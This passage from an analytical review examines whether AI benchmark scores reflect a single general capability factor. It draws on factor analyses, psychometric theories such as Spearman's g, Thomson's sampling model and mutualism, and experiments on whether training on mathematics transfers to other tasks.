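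The individual correlations are much less certain than these medians suggest, because some pairs of benchmarks share only five models. A standard way to approximate the 95% interval for a correlation $r$ is to convert it to $\operatorname{artanh}(r)$, add and subtract $1.96/\sqrt{n-3}$, and convert back. For $r = 0.73$ and $n = 5$ shared models, that is $0.93 \pm 1.39$, which gives an interval of very roughly −0.4 to 0.98. So for such a pair, the data can't rule out that the two tests are unrelated. The median over about a hundred pairs is more certain, but less than it would be if the pairs were independent, because many of them share models and benchmarks.

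Benchmarks also differ in how widely the release dates of the tested models are spread, and a wider spread tends to inflate correlations. In Epoch AI's data, METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task an agent can complete, has results for models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Fiction.liveBench, a test of reading long stories, has results only for models released since December 2024, so its correlations with other benchmarks may be lower.

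*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed scores from 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, which avoided the problem of tiny samples. Parallel analysis supported keeping one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it. Zhu found a similar result with 96 model configurations (a model at two reasoning settings counts twice) that had complete scores on 12 benchmarks. The first component explained 79% of the variance, and the second had an eigenvalue of 0.91, below the 1.57 that parallel analysis required. The two results are not fully independent, because both use scores from the same leaderboard, run by Artificial Analysis.

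Haznitrama and colleagues then looked for abilities that the ten benchmarks might miss. They built a benchmark, NeuroCognition, from three tests that psychologists use with people, and gave it to ten models. One was Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. The others tested keeping track of where tokens are hidden and noticing when an unstated sorting rule changes. A model's average over the three tests correlated at 0.86 with its average on standard benchmarks, but scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.09. With ten models, the confidence interval for that second correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this is weak evidence that visual puzzles lie outside the general factor.

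### What remains after the first dimension

In its Claudiness essay, Epoch AI ran PCA on the data behind the ECI as of late 2025, using only benchmarks created since 2023. The first component explained only about half the variance. If Epoch AI standardised the scores in the usual way, the average correlation between benchmarks can't have been higher than about 0.5, compared with a median of 0.73 in its correlation matrix. One likely reason is that the matrix included only benchmarks that shared at least five models with every other benchmark, while the PCA also included less common tests of video, games and operating a computer. The two analyses also used different kinds of correlation, and only the PCA needed missing scores to be filled in.

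The second component was small, and parallel analysis showed that it was on the borderline of what chance would produce. Seven benchmarks accounted for over 80% of its total squared weight.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight on the second component |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Simulated office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
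| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Visual physics puzzles | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model scores high on this component if it is better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than its general capability would suggest. The five highest-scoring models were all from Anthropic's Claude family, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The lowest five included both GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini, a small model released over a year earlier, so the component was not simply another measure of general capability.

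Epoch AI counts this as a bit of evidence that developers have to put resources into each ability separately, since Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on mathematics but behind it on software engineering, which makes it less likely that the second component was an accident of one dataset. Only one of the seven benchmarks in the table is among the twelve that dominate the first component. The other six have weights of 0.19 or less on it, so the second component mostly describes tests that the general score doesn't capture well.

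Another way to look for extra dimensions is to test whether they help predict scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) applies this test to 84 models and 133 benchmarks. The method hides some known scores, estimates them using different numbers of dimensions, and compares the errors. Two dimensions gave the smallest error. The first was general capability, and 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlated positively with it, even when the calculation used only reported scores. The second separated subject areas. It may partly reflect how much each model had trained on the kind of task in the benchmark, which would suggest that this training did not transfer.

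Zhu tried both approaches on the same data and got different answers. Parallel analysis kept one factor. Zhu then removed one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For the four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work, a model's average on the other tests explained 77% of the variance in its score, while three factors explained 81%. The three factors also gave better predictions for seven of the other eight benchmarks. They improved predictions only with linear methods. Methods based on decision trees predicted better with the single average, but they were less accurate overall.

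The two answers are compatible because one test requires a much larger second dimension than the other. With 96 configurations and 12 benchmarks, parallel analysis would count a second dimension only if it explained more variance than one and a half benchmarks contribute. A much smaller dimension can still improve predictions slightly.

### People and models on one scale

All of these analyses compare AI models with one another. One dimension is not enough to describe the scores when people take the same tests. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but hardly better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models do well on GPQA and poorly on the puzzles. The ECI can't represent this pattern, because it predicts that whichever has the higher capability, the person or the model, will score higher on every benchmark.

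The four-axis version of the ECI, from September 2026, was an attempt to solve this problem. Its developers added nine groups of human test-takers, from average people up to committees of experts, and gave every model and human group four abilities. The expected score of test-taker $m$ on benchmark $b$ is roughly

$$\text{score}(m,b) = c_b + (1-c_b)\,\sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{bk}\,\theta_{mk} - d_b\Big),$$

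where $\theta_{mk}$ is the test-taker's ability on axis $k$, $a_{bk}$ is how much that ability counts on the benchmark, $d_b$ is the difficulty and $c_b$ is the score from guessing. A benchmark of visual puzzles can depend almost entirely on one ability and a science benchmark on another, so a person can beat a model on the first and lose on the second.

The developers named each axis after the benchmarks that depended on it most purely. The best models scored above every human group on the axis for scientific knowledge and reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, the best model scored 95%, experts in the relevant field scored 81%, and skilled people from outside the field scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing. The developers caution that such tests reward broad recall more than the ability to do science. The best models were still below human experts on the axis for fluid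 intelligence, which is defined by ARC-AGI and similar puzzles. They scored higher than average people in six of the ten runs and lower in the other four. On the third axis, which covers long agentic tasks, the best models were roughly level with skilled non-experts.

The fourth axis, "Legacy QA", consists mainly of older question-answering tests. People score higher on it than the best models, but nobody has run the tests that define the axis on current frontier models. The developers call this lead an artefact of the data and left the axis out of their forecasts.

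Only 6% of the table was filled, with about six scores for the average test-taker, and the axes depended on the developers' assumptions about experts and successive model releases. Even with these assumptions, runs with three axes split between two solutions. The developers chose four axes partly because the results were then consistent, so four is not a measurement of how many abilities exist. The case for more than one axis is much stronger, since it follows directly from people and models finding different benchmarks hard.

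Haznitrama and colleagues saw a similar reversal with Raven's matrices. People got about 43% correct on the text version and 81% on the pictures, while the models did better on text than on images. Only nine people took the text version in each answer format.

### Why the counts differ

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that one component explained 90% of the variance on five benchmarks, while *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon et al., 2025) identified eight separate skills. The table compares the main analyses.

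| Study | Models | Tests | Method and stopping rule | Share of first dimension | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Rotated factor analysis, Hull method | 33% | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Confirmatory factor analysis, revised to fit | 66% | 1 general, 1 narrower |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | PCA | Nearly 80% | 3 described |
| Holm and colleagues | 83 | 8 | PCA and factor analysis, two stopping rules | 75% | 1 |
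| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Factor analysis, Kaiser rule and a variance target | Not comparable | 8 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Factor analysis, parallel analysis | 72% of shared variance | 5 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | PCA, Kaiser rule | 90% | 1 |
| Epoch AI | Those with 8 or more scores | Benchmarks since 2023 | PCA with filled-in scores, parallel analysis | About half | 1, and 1 borderline |
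| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis, parallel analysis | 75% | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | PCA, parallel analysis | 79% | 1 |
| *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* | 84 | 133 | Matrix completion, smallest prediction error | Not comparable | 2 |
| Four-axis ECI | AI models and 9 human groups | 6% of scores present | Bayesian item response model | Not comparable | 4, set by the developers |

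The choice of models affects the result because correlations depend on how much the models differ in overall strength. Suppose each test score is the sum of a shared part with variance 3 and a test-specific part with variance 1. Any two tests then correlate at 3/4, and with ten tests the first component explains 77.5% of the variance. If the analyst keeps only models of similar overall strength and the shared variance falls to 1, the correlation drops to 1/2 and the first component's share to 55%, even though the tests and how they relate to ability haven't changed. Studies that mix small old models with large new ones will therefore tend to find a stronger general dimension than studies of close rivals.

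The choice of tests matters at least as much. A battery can look one-dimensional because all its tests are alike, as with the MMLU subjects in Ilić and Gignac's study. Another example is *AGC-Bench* (2026), a creativity benchmark on which one factor explained 81.5% of the variance in 83 models' scores across six domains. A factor remained after the analysis removed what fluid reasoning could explain. The 81.5% share is as large as those from batteries of science, coding and general knowledge, so a high percentage does little to show how broad a dimension is.

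A high percentage can also reflect something other than differences among models. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that the first component explains 95% of the variance for ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The analysis apparently used a table with a row for each task and a column for each model, and standardised the columns. If so, the first component would largely show that tasks that are hard for one model are hard for the others too.

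Stopping rules, which determine how many components to keep, account for much of the remaining difference. Maimon and colleagues used the Kaiser rule together with a target for total variance explained. The Kaiser rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning it explains more variance than a single test. With 44 tests, several components can pass that threshold by chance. Holm and colleagues applied the Kaiser rule and parallel analysis to five leaderboards, including their own. The Kaiser rule gave one factor on three of them and two on the other two. Parallel analysis gave two factors on every leaderboard except their own.

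Small factors pass parallel analysis more easily when the sample is large. On one of the leaderboards, with 2,859 models and six tests, the first factor had a share of 97%, but parallel analysis also kept a second with 3%. Zhu's study had only 96 configurations, so a second dimension would have had to be large to be detected. Kearns's finding of five factors therefore does not directly contradict Zhu's finding of one, because Kearns's sample was more than 40 times as large.

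Even the percentages in the table have different denominators. PCA gives a share of all the variance in the scores, while some factor analyses give a share of only the variance the factors explain. On the Danish tests, the first dimension accounts for 75% by the first measure and 93% by the second. Zhu's figures also vary with the choice of analysis. The first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance in the main analysis. This rose to 90% with one row per model instead of one per reasoning setting, and to 94.5% with rank correlations.

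The number of dimensions found depends so heavily on these choices that arguing over the exact count isn't very useful. The general dimension is robust for AI models on popular, mostly text-based benchmarks. The evidence for smaller dimensions is weaker but still fairly convincing, because they improve predictions and match what particular developers are known to work on. For someone choosing between two recent models of similar overall strength, the smaller dimensions may matter more than the general one.

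### Testing safety benchmarks against the first component

The first component can also show whether a new benchmark measures anything that ordinary tests don't. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) used it to reduce each model's results on ordinary benchmarks to a single capabilities score, then checked how closely results on AI safety benchmarks followed that score across models. If the two rise together, developers can present ordinary progress as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to.

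About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability, including tests of truthfulness and of resistance to a fixed set of adversarial inputs. Tests of bias, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) and resistance to attacks that adapt to the model were much less closely tied to it. Safety scores for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for the risk of helping to make weapons fell as capability rose. A developer who simply builds a more capable model can expect better scores on some safety tests and worse scores on others.

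When a safety benchmark correlates highly with general capability, a better score is poor evidence that a specific safety technique worked. To show that, a developer would have to compare models of equal general capability, with and without the technique. The benchmark can still be useful, since people may want truthful models whatever the reason for their truthfulness.

The results for agents are less consistent. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compares 18 models on several agent-safety benchmarks and two measures of general capability. The median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22. The first component explained 49% of the variance, about as much as in Epoch AI's analysis, but unlike in that analysis, the tests did not all load in the same direction. Safety on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, loaded in the opposite direction from general capability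 and from resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. AgentHarm's direction reversed when the analysis left out Meta's models. The study therefore does not infer a general safety factor, and a good score on one of these benchmarks is weak evidence about the others.

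## Does a strong general factor show a single underlying ability?

A strong general factor means that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, but it doesn't show why. The cause could be a single ability, as in Epoch AI's "deep" world, or separate spending on every skill, as in its "contingent" world. The two worlds can produce identical correlations, even though progress on one skill transfers to others only in the deep world.

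### Identical correlations from opposite causes

Suppose that model $m$'s score on test $a$ is

$$x_{ma} = t_m + u_{ma},$$

where $t$ is the same on every test and $u$ is independent from test to test. If $t$ has a standard deviation of $\sigma_t$ across models and $u$ has one of $\sigma_u$, any two tests correlate at

$$r = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_u^2}.$$

In a contingent version of this example, developers train their models separately in ten skills, and training in one skill does nothing for the other nine. The shared part $t$ reflects the developer's budget, which grows every year, so newer models usually get more training in every skill. The independent part $u$ reflects luck and the developer's priorities. If $\sigma_t$ is twice $\sigma_u$, the correlation between any two skills is 4/5, or 0.8, and the first component explains $0.8 + 0.2/10 = 82\%$ of the variance. This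 general factor is as strong as the ones most studies of AI models find, even though there is no transfer between skills.

In a deep version, $t$ is a single general ability and $u$ is whatever is peculiar to each test. The equation and the numbers stay the same, so PCA, factor analysis and parallel analysis, which all start from the correlations, give the same results in both versions. Adding more models or more tests of the same kind doesn't help tell the versions apart. The difference appears only when somebody trains one skill and measures the others, as in the earlier example of algebra, translation and spreadsheets.

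Models of the same generation have more similar budgets. If $\sigma_t$ falls to half of $\sigma_u$, the correlation drops to 0.2 and the first component's share to 28%. A single ability would also vary less among models of the same generation, so a drop like this is not evidence for the contingent world.

Model size and model family, like the budget, can make scores on different tests correlate. Larger models tend to score higher on most tests. If a leaderboard lists a hundred modified copies of one strong model and a hundred of one weak model, and the strong one is better on every test, all the tests will correlate highly even though the data amount to a comparison of two models. Developers also train on overlapping collections of internet text, as Krakauer notes. A developer who uses twice as much mixed text trains the model on more algebra, law and French, whether or not learning any of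 these helps with the others.

### Three explanations from psychology

Psychologists have argued over the same problem for more than a century. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, explained the positive correlations between people's test scores by a single general intelligence, later called $g$. The argument also relied on the pattern of the correlations. If one factor is the only thing the tests share, the correlation between tests $a$ and $b$ is the product of their loadings, $l_a l_b$. Then for any third test $c$,

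$$\frac{r_{ac}}{r_{bc}} = \frac{l_a}{l_b},$$

whichever test $c$ is. The columns of the correlation table are therefore proportional to one another. Spearman found roughly this pattern in real data and took it as proof of a general factor.

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, produced the same pattern using 145 dice and ten imaginary tests. Of the dice, 109 counted towards only one test each and 36 counted towards several, but none counted towards more than five. For each of 36 imaginary pupils, Thomson and some students threw all the dice and added up the dice belonging to each test. The scores passed Spearman's check for a general factor, although there was none.

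Thomson compared the correlations expected from this arrangement with those expected if 19 dice counted towards every test. The two sets differed by only 0.016 on average, and he estimated that it would take more than a thousand pupils to tell them apart. He had chosen the arrangement deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that overlapping factors usually look like a general factor. He also warned readers not to conclude that general ability is a fiction, since the mathematics didn't settle whether it exists.

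In Thomson's later theory, each test draws on a random sample from a large pool of small mental "bonds", and two tests correlate because their samples overlap. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, defends Spearman by pointing out that a bond which can help with any test is already a piece of general ability, so Thomson has only divided general intelligence into small parts. This is a good objection to the later theory but not to Thomson's earlier dice model, in which no die counted toward every test. We can't tell from the data which side is right, because *Measuring mental capacity* (2013) shows that the two models are "statistically indistinguishable", although they describe the brain very differently.

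An explanation like Thomson's is plausible for AI benchmarks. A legal test and a programming test may both require a model to follow long instructions, keep track of details and give its answer in a set format. Training that improves one of these skills would help on both tests but might do nothing for a test of visual puzzles.

A third explanation is mutualism, in which separate abilities help one another grow. *A dynamical model of general intelligence* (2006) showed that this can produce positive correlations with no $g$ in the model. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, give the growth equation for each mental process as

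$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{M_{ij}\,x_i x_j}{K_i}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the level of process $i$, $a_i$ is its speed of growth, $K_i$ is the limit it would reach alone, and $M_{ij}$ is how much process $j$ helps it. Growth stops when

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\,x_j.$$

Suppose there are only two processes, each helps the other by an amount $c$, and their limits are uncorrelated and vary equally from person to person. The correlation between the processes is then $2c/(1+c^2)$, which is 0.8 when $c = 0.5$. With ten processes, each gets help from nine others, so a $c$ of only about 0.09 gives correlations of 0.8 and a first component that explains 82% of the variance, the same as in the budget example. But here much of the gain transfers, because raising one process's limit by 1 point eventually raises that process by 1.4 points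 and each of the other nine by about 0.5.

| Explanation | Why scores correlate | What else improves when training raises one skill |
|---|---|---|
| Single ability | It contributes to every test | Everything |
| Overlapping processes | Tests share some of the processes they need | Tests that use the trained process |
| Mutualism | Skills help one another grow | Many other skills, perhaps after a delay |
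| Separate investment | Developers pay for every skill | Nothing |

A general factor could be a common cause or only a summary. Van der Maas and colleagues illustrate the difference with thermometers and economic indices. Several poor thermometers agree because temperature causes all their readings. An economic index rises when many industries do well, but it only summarises their performance and causes nothing. After a century of research, there is still no agreement on what $g$ is in people.

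Repeated tests can provide evidence that a single set of scores cannot. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* followed 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning with visual patterns, and those who started out reasoning better gained more vocabulary. Mutualism predicts this and accounted for the changes better than $g$ theory did. AI researchers could likewise test a model repeatedly during training. They can also train identical copies of a model on different subjects, an experiment psychologists can't run on people.

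### How much of the general factor is model size?

Kearns argues that the general factor in AI benchmarks is largely a stand-in for model size. For each of the 19 reasoning tests described earlier, Kearns used an S-shaped curve to predict each model's score from its number of parameters. Size explained 12% to 52% of the variance, depending on the test. Kearns then took the differences between the models' actual and predicted scores and correlated them between tests. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 62% to 49%.

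So size accounts for part of the general factor, but 0.48 is still a clear positive manifold, similar to the correlations between mental tests in people. In the equation $x = t + u$, a fall from 0.64 to 0.48 means that the variance of $t$ fell by 48%, which is about what one would expect if size explained half of the shared dimension. Kearns found separately that size explained 47% of the variance in the largest factor, but in Ilić and Gignac's sample it explained only 25% of the general factor.

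Kearns also reports that the dominant factor breaks up. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor explained 72% of the shared variance. In Kearns's model, which includes size, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was illusory. But Kearns's model also transforms the scores to allow for the S-shaped curves. With the same transformation and no information about size, the factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, so the transformation must have caused most of the split, and controlling for size had little effect. The three factors also all rise with model size, so they probably still have a good deal in common.

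Kearns also tested whether the new model predicts better. In each round, Kearns left out one of the 19 tests, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, and used the weaker 80% of models to predict how the strongest 20% would do on the missing test. The average squared error was 1.16 for Kearns's model and 1.47 for PCA. Kearns's model did better on 12 of the 19 tests, but the overall difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64). One test, on working out when somebody could have done something, accounted for about 70% of the overall difference.

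A more basic problem with controlling for size is that size may be one of the causes of general ability. If larger networks have more of a single ability, holding size constant removes some of the variation in that ability, which is what the analysis is meant to detect. In the deep version of the earlier example, tests correlated at 0.8. If size explained half the variance in the single ability, controlling for it would lower the correlation to 0.67, even though that ability still drove every score.

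Parameter count is also an incomplete measure of scale. Two models of the same size may have trained on very different amounts of text, so the remaining 0.48 could still partly reflect scale. Kearns says that the statistical model is observational and cannot establish causes.

### How much of it is release date?

Krakauer used a similar method to control for time in a set of 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analyzing each model's distance from the line. Release date alone explained 47% of the variance in scores on GSM8K and 72% on GPQA Diamond. Removing its effect reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive, with an average of 0.71, and parallel analysis still supported one component.

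This makes it very unlikely that the general factor exists only because newer models are better. It doesn't rule out the contingent world, because companies that release models in the same month can have very different budgets. The two objections to controlling for size also apply here. If there is a single ability that improves over time, removing the time trend would remove some of its variance, and a straight line won't remove the trend completely if progress speeds up or slows down.

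Krakauer also makes the bolder claim that the general factor rose and then fell as companies began to specialise. To support this, Krakauer split the models into four periods and analysed four benchmarks in each.

| Period | Models | First component | Second eigenvalue, as printed | Second eigenvalue, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
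| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.41 |

The apparent large fall to 64% in the last period, the one with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, is based on only four models. With so few, even four unrelated tests would give a first component that explains roughly 60% of the variance on average, and often a second eigenvalue above 1. Krakauer accepts that the data can't confirm a second factor in this period.

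The printed eigenvalues also appear to be too large by a factor of $n/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of models. This happens when an analyst divides by $n$ to standardise the scores and by $n-1$ to compute the correlations. Krakauer's appendix gives 0.24 and 0.42 for the two middle periods, which are the printed values with this error removed. The correction is largest when there are few models. In the earliest period it lowers the second eigenvalue from 1.24 to 0.83, below Krakauer's threshold of 1, so the apparent second factor disappears.

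Krakauer attributes the remaining change, a fall from 92% to 80% between the middle periods, to real differences in how companies were building models. With only seven or eight models in each period, the correlations are too uncertain to support this. For eight models, an observed correlation of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.98.

Krakauer treats the strong general factor within these periods as the best evidence that the factor isn't just a product of time, since the models in each period are close in age. But models from the same period can differ widely in strength. Llama 2 70B Chat and GPT-4 both belong to the period that began in March 2023, and they score 0 and 58 on Krakauer's general scale, which runs from 0 to 100. Differences in size and spending could produce a gap that large whether or not a single ability underlies the scores.

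Krakauer also looks for specialisation by subtracting the first component from the scores. Seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24, and Krakauer interprets this as a set of trade-offs between abilities. Most of this pattern comes from the arithmetic of the subtraction. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so each model's five remaining scores must add up to nearly zero, which alone produces an average correlation of about −1/4. The individual pairs are more informative. The two hardest mathematics and science tests still correlate at 0.59, which fits a smaller dimension for difficult reasoning, though 19 models is a small sample.

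### Is there a real common cause?

The best argument for a common cause is that a single network answers every question, and when developers make it larger and train it longer on the same mix of text, scores rise on most tests at once. Psychologists have no comparable evidence for people and can only infer general intelligence from correlations. Early language models also outperformed specialised systems on tasks nobody had trained them for individually. The general factor has remained after every control that researchers have tried, although each control removed part of it.

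A common cause of benchmark scores doesn't have to be a common ability. A larger network trained on more mixed text is exposed to more algebra and more contract law, and it has more room to store both. It could learn the two separately, and its scores on both would still rise. Scale would then be the common cause, and a developer who added only algebra text would see no improvement in law. The experiments with larger networks therefore support a common cause much more strongly than they support transfer.

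The opposing argument is that developers choose what their models become good at. Krakauer points out that they know which benchmarks people will use and train with those in mind, which has no real parallel in psychological testing of people. Developers also spend heavily on specialised data, including reinforcement learning environments for particular industries. Epoch AI considers this spending stronger evidence for the contingent world than Anthropic's particular profile of strengths. If training on mathematics improved everything else, the spending would be hard to justify. But Epoch AI adds that developers might spend this way even if reinforcement learning generalises very well. A company that needs a good accounting model next month may find it quicker to train on accounting than to wait for transfer.

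*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) makes a philosophical version of the case by separating two ideas that people often confuse, generality and realism. Generality is a model's average performance over a wide range of tasks, which is the average of $f_M(t)$ if $f_M(t)$ is model $M$'s performance on task $t$. Realism is the further claim that this performance comes from a hidden property called intelligence, so that the model's performance on every task follows from a hidden description $I(M)$.

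Dhar and colleagues illustrate the difference with three engineers building robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer improves average performance across all three sports. Another concentrates on handball and badminton, and the robot can't play polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind all three and fails, because the sports make incompatible demands. An engineer can therefore aim for breadth, and measure it, without believing in a hidden cause. The example can't show that language models have no such cause, because Dhar and colleagues built the incompatibility into it. Only experiments can settle whether mathematics and law make incompatible demands on a network.

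A single underlying ability doesn't easily explain the smaller dimensions that match what particular companies work on, such as Anthropic's focus on agentic coding. Developers' choices about what to train can't easily be the whole explanation either, because early language models could do far more than anybody had deliberately taught them. Overlapping processes and mutualism both allow transfer that is real but uneven, and they predict a general factor as strong as a single ability would produce.

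### Abilities that the tests leave out

A general factor describes only the tests that went into it. If an ability has no effect on any score in the battery, two models can differ greatly in that ability and still get identical results on every test. Testing more models or lengthening the existing tests won't reveal the difference. This is partly why Haznitrama and colleagues saw their strong single factor as a sign of a limitation in popular benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing.

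Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, tries to put a number on how many directions a set of benchmarks covers. The measure is the effective dimension,

$$d = \frac{k^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $k$ is the number of benchmarks and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues. It equals 1 if one component explains everything and $k$ if the benchmarks are all uncorrelated. In the budget example with ten tests, it is about 1.5 when the correlation is 0.8 and 7.4 when the correlation is 0.2, even though the models have ten separate skills in both cases.

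| Models | Benchmarks | Effective dimension | Typical correlation it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 458 from an open leaderboard | 6 | 1.88 | 0.66 |
| The top half of these | 6 | 2.86 | 0.47 |
| 49 frontier models | 31, more varied | 7.12 | 0.33 |

The correlations in the last column follow from Wang's figures and make the rows easier to compare, since a set of 31 benchmarks can have a far higher effective dimension than a set of six. The correlations fall as the models become more alike in strength and as the tests become more varied. For the second row, Wang picked the top half of models by average score, which by itself lowers the correlations. A model that is weak on one test can get into the top half only by being strong on others, so strengths and weaknesses look like trade-offs.

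Wang then asks how much two models with the same scores can differ. Under certain assumptions about the shape of models' abilities, the possible difference has two parts. The part within the directions the benchmarks cover shrinks slowly as researchers add benchmarks. With three effective dimensions, halving it takes four times as many benchmarks, and with five it takes sixteen times as many. The part outside those directions shrinks only if somebody adds a new kind of test.

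Wang split 12 benchmarks at random into two groups of six, 500 times, and ranked the leading models on each group. In 92% of the splits, the two groups had different top models. The leading models were close together, so small differences could easily change the order, and little can be inferred from this about comparisons between strong and weak models. But someone choosing between two leading models could get a different answer by using a different, equally reasonable set of tests.

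Testing a neglected ability could also help distinguish the deep world from the contingent one. Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, whose questions have not leaked into training data, and checking whether its scores follow the general factor. They should follow it in the deep world, because the single ability would help with that task too. In the contingent world, scores on a neglected skill should stay flat while others improve. Epoch AI sees two obstacles to this test. Outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for them. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, so the best-known unusual tests will tend to be ones that make models look narrow.

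## Does training on some tasks improve performance on others?

In experiments that test transfer directly, training on some tasks usually improves performance on others at least somewhat, but how much depends on how researchers train the model, for how long, and how they score the tests.

### Early experiments

Around 2020, researchers usually built a system for a language task by fine-tuning a pre-trained model on thousands of examples of that task. Some tried fine-tuning on a different, "intermediate" task first. *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding* (2020) covers 110 combinations of intermediate and target task, all with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Intermediate tasks that required complex reasoning, such as choosing the most plausible ending for a passage, tended to help most. The results were not enough to identify which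 skills transferred. Models that still did well on exercises resembling their pre-training also did better on the target task, so some of the bad results may have come from models forgetting what they had learned in pre-training.

Researchers next trained models on many tasks at once and tested them on types of task the models had never seen. In 2021 Google fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model, FLAN, on dozens of datasets rewritten as instructions, leaving out every dataset of the type to be tested. With no examples of the new task in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. In the same year, a collaboration led by the company Hugging Face built T0, which often beat models up to 16 times its size on unseen types of task. Both models presumably improved partly because they learned to treat a prompt as an instruction. Developers now teach this to almost every model,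 so researchers running new experiments have to test for other kinds of transfer.

Developers had also long suspected that including computer code in the pre-training data improves reasoning in ordinary language, but the evidence came mostly from finished models that differed in many other ways. In 2024, Aryabumi and colleagues at Cohere pre-trained comparable models with and without code. Including code modestly raised scores on natural-language reasoning, by up to 8.2% of the text-only model's score.

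### Training on mathematics alone

Mathematics is the most popular subject for training reasoning models. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether gains in mathematics carry over to other tasks. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems using different methods.

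For supervised fine-tuning, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote worked solutions, and Huan and colleagues kept those that reached the right answer. One copy of the base model learned to imitate solutions that included a long stretch of "thinking" before the answer, and another learned from solutions without it. A third copy learned from its own attempts, by RLVR. Each copy went through the problems about one and a half times. These are the scores from the 2025 version of the paper, in per cent:

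| Test | Base model | SFT with thinking | SFT without thinking | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics** | | | | |
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| **Other reasoning** | | | | |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
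| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| **Non-reasoning** | | | | |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

The RLVR model improved on all twelve tests. Its average rose from 28 to 54 in mathematics, from 30 to 51 in other reasoning and from 46 to 53 on the non-reasoning tests. (The paper prints 60.0 for other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0.) The SFT model with thinking did nearly as well in mathematics and reached 45 in other reasoning, but its non-reasoning average fell to 21. Researchers call such a loss forgetting because they assume the new training has erased an ability.

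### The transferability index

To compare models that started from different scores, Huan and colleagues defined a transferability index. For each group of tests $g$, it starts with the average relative gain,

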